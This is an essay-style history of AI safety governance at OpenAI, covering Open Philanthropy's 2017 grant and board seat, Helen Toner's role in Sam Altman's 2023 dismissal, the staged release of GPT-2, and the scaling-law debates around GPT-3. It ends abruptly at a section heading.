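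Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise its readers, and explained that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan well ten years ahead, so it valued a close relationship with a leading lab, which would help it react to whatever happened, more than any particular line of research.

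Open Philanthropy recalled that it, too, had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, since institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. The sources listed for the grant include Scott Alexander's essay against open AI. Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", because OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view. A year later, OpenAI committed in its Charter to publishing less.

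Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It did not say which advisers had helped it identify the two leading labs, so readers could not tell whether they included OpenAI employees.

### Hoffman's objection

The blogger Ben Hoffman, who had once shared a house with Christiano, objected to the grant and to OpenAI's existence. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) describes wealthy donors without technical expertise who gave money to people they trusted to reduce a danger and saw it spent on making the danger worse.

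Hoffman argued that this was so whether or not OpenAI's research was leading toward superintelligence. If it was, he reasoned, DeepMind lost the lead that would have given it time to check its work once OpenAI became a credible rival. Each lab might then skip safety steps because it trusted itself more than the other, and each would hurry more when it saw the other hurrying. Hoffman thought a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it had been alone. He added, citing Alexander and Nick Bostrom, that OpenAI's publications would help less careful groups catch up.

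Hoffman considered it more likely that the research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, Hoffman argued, OpenAI was doing useful ordinary research and was right to share it. But by presenting this work as a route to safe superintelligence, it drew money, talent and attention away from groups working on the actual problem, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Karnofsky's weekly visits would also take time he could have given to other safety work.

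Hoffman's two cases are better arguments against OpenAI than against the grant. OpenAI already existed in 2017 and had other donors, so refusing it money would not have restored DeepMind's comfortable lead. To argue against the grant itself, he needed to show either that the money made OpenAI a stronger competitor or that Karnofsky would achieve too little to justify the grant. Hoffman wrote more about what Karnofsky's time was worth than about what he might do with it.

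Hoffman wrote that he had asked many people concerned with AI risk about OpenAI. They often tried to make the best case for it, but he had found nobody who would claim, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay thanked him for saying what many people had presumably been thinking privately, and suggested that Elon Musk's status had made them reluctant to point out a mistake. These are impressions from one social circle, though they fit the gap between MIRI's warm public welcome to OpenAI and what Nate Soares later admitted he had thought.

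### The replies

Several readers told Hoffman that it made little sense to describe a race between two labs, because Facebook's AI laboratory, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu were all doing advanced research before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber, another commenter, agreed that an arms race had begun but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and Schreiber expected governments in Asia to respond. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy also seemed to consider DeepMind the only other serious lab.

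Christiano, speaking only for himself, gave the fullest reply. He agreed that, other things being equal, more groups are harder to coordinate than fewer, but thought Hoffman had greatly overstated the effect. He thought another lab might even improve coordination if it meant well and could make credible promises. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind would probably do something destructive, would decline to back another lab because adding one makes a race worse on average. If not, Christiano thought, the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to a good outcome.

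He also thought that publishing had little effect on the race, because computing hardware and skilled researchers would matter much more than access to 2017 research results in deciding who was at the frontier years later. He thought safety advocates who wanted a concession from OpenAI would do better to ask for more work on alignment or closer cooperation with competitors. He admitted that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment, and that he would have liked it to explain its openness differently.

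Christiano was right about hardware, and OpenAI's leaders were reaching the same conclusion that summer. His argument about good intentions is harder to accept because it depends on OpenAI keeping them, and Hoffman doubted that outsiders could rely on this. One commenter had told him that OpenAI was now open in name only, thanks to safety-minded employees and Karnofsky's arrival. Hoffman answered that private hints from insiders count for little compared with public commitments and institutional incentives. He thought that if an organization publicly promises something experts consider harmful, those experts should complain publicly, whatever it plans in private.

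In June another commenter, writing as Aceso Under Glass, linked to new joint research by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences. The collaboration was evidence that two rival labs could cooperate on safety, at least while neither had a valuable product to sell.

Sarah Constantin objected to the way Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI. It had made its largest grant ever to the employer of two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, without publishing a comparison of the organizations and people working on AI safety. From outside, Constantin wrote, "this looks like nepotism". She later added that it is fine to find candidates through friends, but that a funder should then use some impersonal test to choose between them. She also saw a deeper problem with paying for influence, because a charity that funds a group in order to improve it has its effect in private, while one that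 funds the most effective group can show its donors what the group did.

Aceso Under Glass, a friend of Dario Amodei, answered that most of the other big players were companies or government bodies and could not take donations. She also thought Open Philanthropy's grants were not meant to be prizes in a fair competition. Her answer explains why OpenAI was the natural choice for a funder that wanted a seat at a leading lab, but it does not address the problem of closed doors. Hoffman was less troubled by the friendships, since Open Philanthropy had similar ties to MIRI. He worried more about giving large sums to whoever already had the most in order to influence them.

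### Would OpenAI have found the money anyway?

After OpenAI became a commercial success, critics asked whether Open Philanthropy's grant had helped speed it up. A defender who had reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to get started. OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant. The defender thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. By this account, the grant might even have slowed OpenAI down a little.

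Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, roughly a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending that year at about $32 million. One year's payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered nearly a third of that. The nonprofit received around $135 million from all its donors over the years, so the grant, if paid in full, made up more than a fifth of its donations.

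One skeptic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough for a company like Microsoft to invest $1 billion. With 105 draws, OpenAI has a 65% chance of at least one such success, and the 30 more that Open Philanthropy paid for raise that to 74%. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how a grant can matter even to a lab with other donors.

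The defender rejected this model, having sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, and watched it raise money on a good story and modest progress. The defender argued that OpenAI did not need to be worth a billion dollars to survive, only to persuade someone to put in the next $30 million, and that in theory it could have called on its founders' pledges. The point about investors is reasonable, but the pledges are poor support for it, because less than 14% of the promised $1 billion ever reached the nonprofit. OpenAI would very probably have found other money, but it might have had to accept a smaller budget or worse terms for a year or two.

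This argument also creates a problem for Open Philanthropy's defenders. If OpenAI could easily replace the grant, Karnofsky could not have got much by threatening to withhold the next payment. His influence would have come from persuasion and his one vote on the board.

That influence is even harder to measure. Open Philanthropy rightly planned to ask each year whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and to review it in more depth after three years. But when someone later asked in public how it had used the seat, the defender of the grant could say only in general terms that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another participant recalled hearing an Open Philanthropy researcher say that the seat had brought about good changes, which a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from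 describing. This account is secondhand, and outsiders can't check it even if it is accurate. OpenAI produced the Charter, with its promise to stop competing, while Karnofsky was a director, but it had plenty of safety-minded employees who could have asked for the same thing.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Hoffman had feared that OpenAI's publications would create new competitors, but Anthropic, which became one of the strongest, was founded by former OpenAI staff and led by two of the people named in Open Philanthropy's disclosures.

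Late that year Karnofsky invited Helen Toner to replace him, according to Wikipedia's article *Helen Toner*. Toner, an AI policy specialist, had once worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy had set up with a five-year, $55 million grant. The board seat therefore stayed with someone close to Open Philanthropy even though its grant to OpenAI had ended by then.

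In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Because anyone can promise to be careful, the paper looks for costly signals, which are statements or actions that would make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it backed down. For example, a company might publicly commit to testing its models, or spend heavily on testing facilities before anyone requires it.

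In one of the paper's three case studies, on companies that release large language models, Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They credited OpenAI for publishing a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023. But they thought its release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this signal, because competitors rushed to catch up and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, which they took as a sign that it wanted to avoid such "frantic corner-cutting".

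This was close to Hoffman's 2017 argument. A member of OpenAI's board had now helped document a case in which OpenAI's success led a rival to rush its safety checks.

According to press accounts at the time, Altman confronted Toner and told her that she had harmed the company. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased some things better. Hetzner (2024), in Fortune's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported an interview in which Toner alleged that Altman had started lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a similar account from The New Yorker, whose source said that Altman had set directors against one another to get rid of her.

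### The dismissal of Altman

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Axios (2023) noted press reports that the CSET paper was one source of tension between him and the board. Toner has said the press greatly overplayed the paper's role. In the interview that Hetzner reported, she said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when the paper appeared, and that his reaction further damaged their trust in him.

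Toner's main complaint was that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. The directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, she said, and on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one.

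Toner repeated the charge about ChatGPT in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Daily Journal reported. Altman testified at the same trial, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. The verdict against Musk was advisory until the judge accepted it, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. It did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

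The dismissal lasted less than five days. Many employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned with a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to remain, and CBS News noted that Toner and McCauley lost their seats. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later described pressure from a company lawyer during the crisis as an attempt at intimidation.

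### What the seat bought, and what it cost

A board seat gave its holder access to internal information and a vote, neither of which a critic could get by publishing essays. An outside critic could not have discovered, for example, that a safety committee had approved one change to GPT-4 rather than three. In 2023, four board votes were enough to remove the chief executive.

The information and authority that came with the board seat proved less useful than they had seemed. The directors learned about the company's most important product from Twitter, so they were not much better informed than the public. They could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else. This does not mean the seat was bound to fail. For a few days after his dismissal, well-informed people thought that Altman might be gone for good, and if he had not returned, the $30 million might now look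 like one of the best AI safety grants ever made. Even then, the benefit would have come from a vote that nobody foresaw in 2017, cast two years after Karnofsky had left.

Public criticism cost much less than the grant, and Alexander's essay had still reached OpenAI's leaders. Such criticism could not force them to act, but a single director usually could not either.

The grant and board seat limited Open Philanthropy's freedom to speak about OpenAI from the start. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication. This is a normal courtesy to a grantee, and Open Philanthropy disclosed it, but readers were no longer getting an outsider's independent opinion of the lab. A director also learns things in confidence and has duties to the organization, so Karnofsky could hardly have published a frank account of OpenAI's failings while he sat on its board.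 Some of the restraint may have outlasted the seat. When someone asked him in 2022 whether OpenAI made departing employees promise not to disparage it, he replied that he didn't know and had not signed such an agreement himself. OpenAI did require departing employees to make that promise, as Hetzner recounted two years later.

Toner tried to keep publishing research while serving as a director. One unfavorable comparison in a policy paper, milder than much of what bloggers had written about OpenAI, started a fight over her place on the board. She and McCauley criticized the company much more directly in The Economist in May 2024, six months after losing their seats. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, but that their experience had convinced them self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of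 profit.

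## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it did not intend to release. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could often continue for a page in coherent prose. OpenAI quoted its Charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that withholding GPT-2 was the beginning of that reduction. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

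Critics of openness had wanted something like the staged release for three years, but most complaints now came from researchers and digital-rights advocates who thought OpenAI should have published the whole model.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the full model's weights, which are the parameter values needed to run it.

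OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release anything more.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each.

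| 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | Share of full size | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Selected partners could study the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.

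### What OpenAI found about misuse

By August, four universities and research centers were studying the models for OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell showed people news articles written by GPT-2, which a person had selected from its outputs as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Cornell also compared the versions on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This is the best evidence that the stages were useful, because an outside test informed OpenAI's next decision. But the test measured whether a single article was believable, and much of the worry was about spammers producing passable comments in huge numbers,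 which doesn't require each comment to be more convincing.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This proved that misuse was possible, but OpenAI found "no strong evidence" that anyone was misusing the model. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size until late August, so the lack of observed misuse by November was only weak evidence about what people would do with one.

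OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. At 95%, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts, it catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 495 posts by real people, so 84% of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% are wrong.

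### The case for publishing everything

In February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had made its decision, regardless of whether the decision was right. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. It had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment, so outsiders couldn't check the danger or work on reducing it. The EFF also worried that if a respected lab stopped publishing openly, others might follow, since private labs already had reasons to keep their code and data to themselves. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model and consult more widely before making such decisions.

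The EFF also criticized the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. The EFF argued that nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake text this way, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. Waiting, it said, would only leave the public ignorant while powerful groups built their own models.

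OpenAI had consulted some outsiders, and it thanked Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute and the law professor Rebecca Crootof, among others, for comments on a draft. But it published no analysis from these consultations, so the EFF's complaint about evidence remains valid.

Many language researchers were harsher. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academics reacted mostly negatively, arguing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In a news report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said OpenAI's decision had put academics "at a big disadvantage".

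Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a more careful argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Unlike knowing about a bomb, knowing about Photoshop offers some protection, because it makes people harder to fool with a doctored picture. Zhang therefore thought the best defense against fake text was to make everyone aware of it. The essay also accused OpenAI of showing off unusually good samples. This accusation was weaker, because Zhang had looked at the wrong file of unselected samples and later conceded that the right one was much closer to OpenAI's examples.

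Critics could not easily argue both that anyone could rebuild GPT-2 and that withholding it hurt academics, since academics who could easily rebuild it had lost little. If rebuilding it took computers that a university department couldn't afford, many spammers couldn't afford them either, so withholding the model kept it from some of the people OpenAI feared would misuse it.

### Practicing on a less dangerous model

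The best defense of OpenAI was that the field needed practice at handling dangerous research, even if GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that anyone building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Since AI had none, OpenAI was creating one. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made a similar argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, written in reply to Zhang. He expected somebody to publish a copy within months, but still thought the field should work out its rules on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

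Other developers began to copy OpenAI. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, citing what others had already released. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the largest version of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for study. Crootof (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the team did so partly because of OpenAI's argument. The team gave the larger versions to researchers who asked, then published them several months later.

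Crootof also warned that a company could exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests. As a remedy, Crootof suggested that developers describe what a withheld system can do and explain why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a rehearsal. When nothing terrible happens, they may remember the caution as foolish and take the next warning less seriously. Willison (2024), discussing an essay in which Clark looked back on the decision, noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

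Clark had hoped the GPT-2 release would be a precedent for caution, but in 2025 OpenAI cited it as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution", which it linked to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company. Brundage said that none of the caution had depended on that belief, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. His description of the release is accurate from May 2019 onward, though in February OpenAI had not told the public that more steps would follow. Brundage also worried that the company was now treating safety concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

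### When publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or reduces harm. They had some ties to the dispute, since Dafoe had commented on OpenAI's draft, Open Philanthropy had helped fund their work, and they thanked Clark and Brundage for suggestions.

Publication helps an attacker who can use the research but could not have produced it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A rough formula, which is not theirs, illustrates the idea. If *a* is the chance that a group can use the published work and *d* is the chance that it would have got the same knowledge without publication, then publication raises the group's chance of having a working tool by *a*(1 − *d*). With invented numbers, a clumsy scammer with *a* = 5% and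 *d* = 0 gains 5 percentage points, an intelligence agency with *a* = 100% and *d* = 90% gains 10, and a competent fraud ring with *a* = 80% and *d* = 10% gains 72.

The zone also depends on what a lab publishes. New ideas help strong groups that almost had them already, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help groups that can't afford to train a model. OpenAI published its ideas but withheld the weights. This did little to stop governments, as the EFF had pointed out, but it did hinder people with less money.

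Whether publishing a weakness helps defenders depends mostly on whether a good remedy exists and how easily it can spread. Publishing software flaws often makes everyone safer because a company can write a complete fix in weeks and send it to every user automatically. Locks are harder to fix. When a researcher explained in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only fully effective remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI often exploits something even harder to change, the habits people rely on to deal with each other. They gave the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. People can't easily stop using voices to recognize each other, and wouldn't want to.

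Shevlane and Dafoe agreed with the EFF that the comparison with software flaws was poor, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The EFF reasoned that the public had to learn about the danger quickly because nobody could issue a repair, while Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publication does less for defenders when there is no easy repair. They also doubted that warning people was as good a remedy as Zhang hoped, because readers who learn to distrust fake text may start distrusting true text as well. Publishing the model might help others build detectors, but Grover's team had found that text is harder to detect if an attacker first discards whatever a detector catches. Some of the main defenders, such as Facebook, also employed many AI researchers who could probably make the same discoveries themselves.

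They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They did not measure that fraction and left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of labs. GPT-2 offers little support for their conclusion, since no misuse had been confirmed by November.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also addresses the argument that somebody else would soon publish GPT-2 anyway. They thought researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they "would want rolled out across the whole field". If everyone who could rebuild a dangerous model uses the argument to justify releasing it, someone certainly will. But if only one lab follows this rule, it just delays publication until another group releases the model.

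### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning, had to decide whether to release a model he had trained at GPT-2's full size. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours of work and only €600 to €800, because Google had lent him its specialized chips for free. On June 6 he announced that he would release the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and he explained his reasons in a long essay.

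A week later, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy (2019) announced that he would not release it. Clark and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, had talked with him for about an hour. He found them respectful and learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, but he wrote that he still wasn't convinced. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI.

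Shlegeris did not persuade Leahy that GPT-2 was dangerous, and Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about it. He was moved by the argument that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Under those norms, researchers could delay a release without being punished or ridiculed, even if their fears turned out to be wrong. Without them, competition would push everyone to take fewer precautions. If Leahy overrode OpenAI's decision because he thought it mistaken, he would make it harder for the next lab to be careful.

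Leahy's sacrifice was smaller than it first appeared. In his *Addendum* (2019), he reported that, with OpenAI's help, he had found his model to be much weaker than theirs. One test measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. OpenAI's model scored 8.6 and Leahy's 109, worse than the record of 99 that OpenAI had beaten. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He had already released his code and a separate model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version.

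One skeptic suggested that Leahy had mostly responded to attention from prestigious people and found a dignified way out of an embarrassing failure. That may be partly true, but an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI had not changed his mind. Leahy also wrote that when he learned how weak the model was, he first thought he might as well release it, but he withheld it as a mostly symbolic gesture of cooperation.

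By the end of August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had published their own replication of the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI was still withholding. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that if they could do it with no experience in language modeling, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text.

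### Influence on Leahy and on OpenAI

Leahy's decision is the clearest example of outside influence in the affair. He had announced a plan and a date but abandoned the plan within a week. He named the person who convinced him and explained the argument. He had no investors and could decide alone.

OpenAI's original decision is much harder to attribute. Dafoe had seen a draft, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was on the board, so people who shared the critics' concerns had a way to raise them. But OpenAI cited its own Charter, not an outsider, and the staff who signed the announcement included Clark, Brundage and Dario Amodei, who already took such risks seriously. A month later OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money, which gave it a commercial reason for secrecy. That motive doesn't explain the GPT-2 decision well, though, because OpenAI released the full model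 for free in November.

OpenAI's clearest change of course that year was toward openness. In February the EFF had asked it to give academics the full model, Zhang had asked for a release date, and Zelikman had suggested sharing the model with selected nonprofit institutions. In May OpenAI began giving larger versions to research partners and moving toward full release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI said it had considered advice from experts and stakeholders, as well as the growing number of groups able to train similar models. That growth alone might have been reason enough for the change. Still, the people who wanted OpenAI to publish more have at least as good a claim to have influenced it in 2019 as those who wanted it to publish less.

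Shlegeris was more an ally of OpenAI than a critic. He had persuaded Leahy, a student, to respect a decision the lab had already made, and had not asked the lab to change anything. His influence on Leahy was limited to one model. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI (Wikiwand, *Connor Leahy*), which set out to build open counterparts to OpenAI's next, much larger model.

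## Disputes over scaling and GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times as large as GPT-2. The dispute over GPT-2 had been about who should have access to the finished model. Some critics of GPT-3 objected to OpenAI building it at all and explaining how, because this showed others a fairly simple way to make AI more powerful.

### The scaling laws

OpenAI had published the theory behind GPT-3 four months earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a penalty for bad predictions. The less probability a model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, the higher its loss. When a model had enough data and training, its loss followed a simple formula:

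L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens. Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. Doubling them cuts it by 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

These returns are small but very regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening in their largest models, though they knew it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. A lab could therefore estimate, before paying to train a much larger model, how well it would predict text.

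Kaplan's team also advised that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this example. Kaplan's team had mostly used very small models, and had judged short training runs using a schedule suited to longer ones, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

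Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a separate term for data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. The estimated exponents α and β were nearly equal, so the best ratio of data to model size stays close to 20 tokens per parameter as models grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined this figure. DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on a wide range of tests.

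| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
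| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

By the scaling rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.5 trillion training tokens, nearly 12 times what GPT-3 got. Most of the large models that came after GPT-3, including those from OpenAI's competitors, were also trained on too few tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues traced to Kaplan's advice and GPT-3's training setup.

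### Why GPT-3 alarmed some readers

OpenAI trained GPT-3, like GPT-2, only to predict the next token. But given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate into English, do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from a college entrance exam. Previously, developers usually had to train a model further for each such task.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known account of why this mattered in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that intelligence emerges when simple networks learn from varied data at a large enough scale, so a lab with a suitable design can get most of the way to AGI by making it bigger. Branwen had once thought this idea sounded like numerology. He had also expected the benefits of size to start running out at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size with no visible change in the trend.

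Branwen also argued that small cuts in loss could matter so much because the last improvements in prediction require the most understanding. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together, and each of these steps lowers the loss a lot. Later steps lower it much less. A model that always picks correctly between "he" and "she" beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or following an argument, lowers the loss even less.

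The scaling laws predicted GPT-3's loss well but not what it would be able to do. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted its abilities quantitatively, or who could say what a model 100 times larger would learn. This was worse for safety than ordinary uncertainty, because a lab could be confident that its next model would be better without knowing in what ways.

Branwen overstated the improvement in one place, writing in the essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, a larger unit based on natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was roughly a quarter. This is equivalent to going from choosing among ten equally likely tokens to choosing among five or six. GPT-3's new abilities are more striking if they came from this smaller improvement.

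GPT-3's low cost also caused alarm. Branwen estimated that training it cost about $5 million. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* later put the cost at $12 million for the final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts, with wide margins of error. Even $49 million is small for a government or a large company, so one of them could soon afford a model 100 times larger.

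Branwen acknowledged that he had always found the argument that perfect prediction requires understanding a bit like a magic trick, since in practice a model might need more text than exists or get stuck on superficial patterns. GPT-3 was evidence that neither problem had occurred yet, but it could not show how far the trend would continue.

He also doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race. Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to copy it, but he thought they lacked OpenAI's belief in scaling. Five months after the announcement, he still could not find a comparable model even a tenth as large. By May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he described DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritizing scaling. A note in the original essay, dated October 2025, answers "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race.

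### The charge that OpenAI shortened the time available

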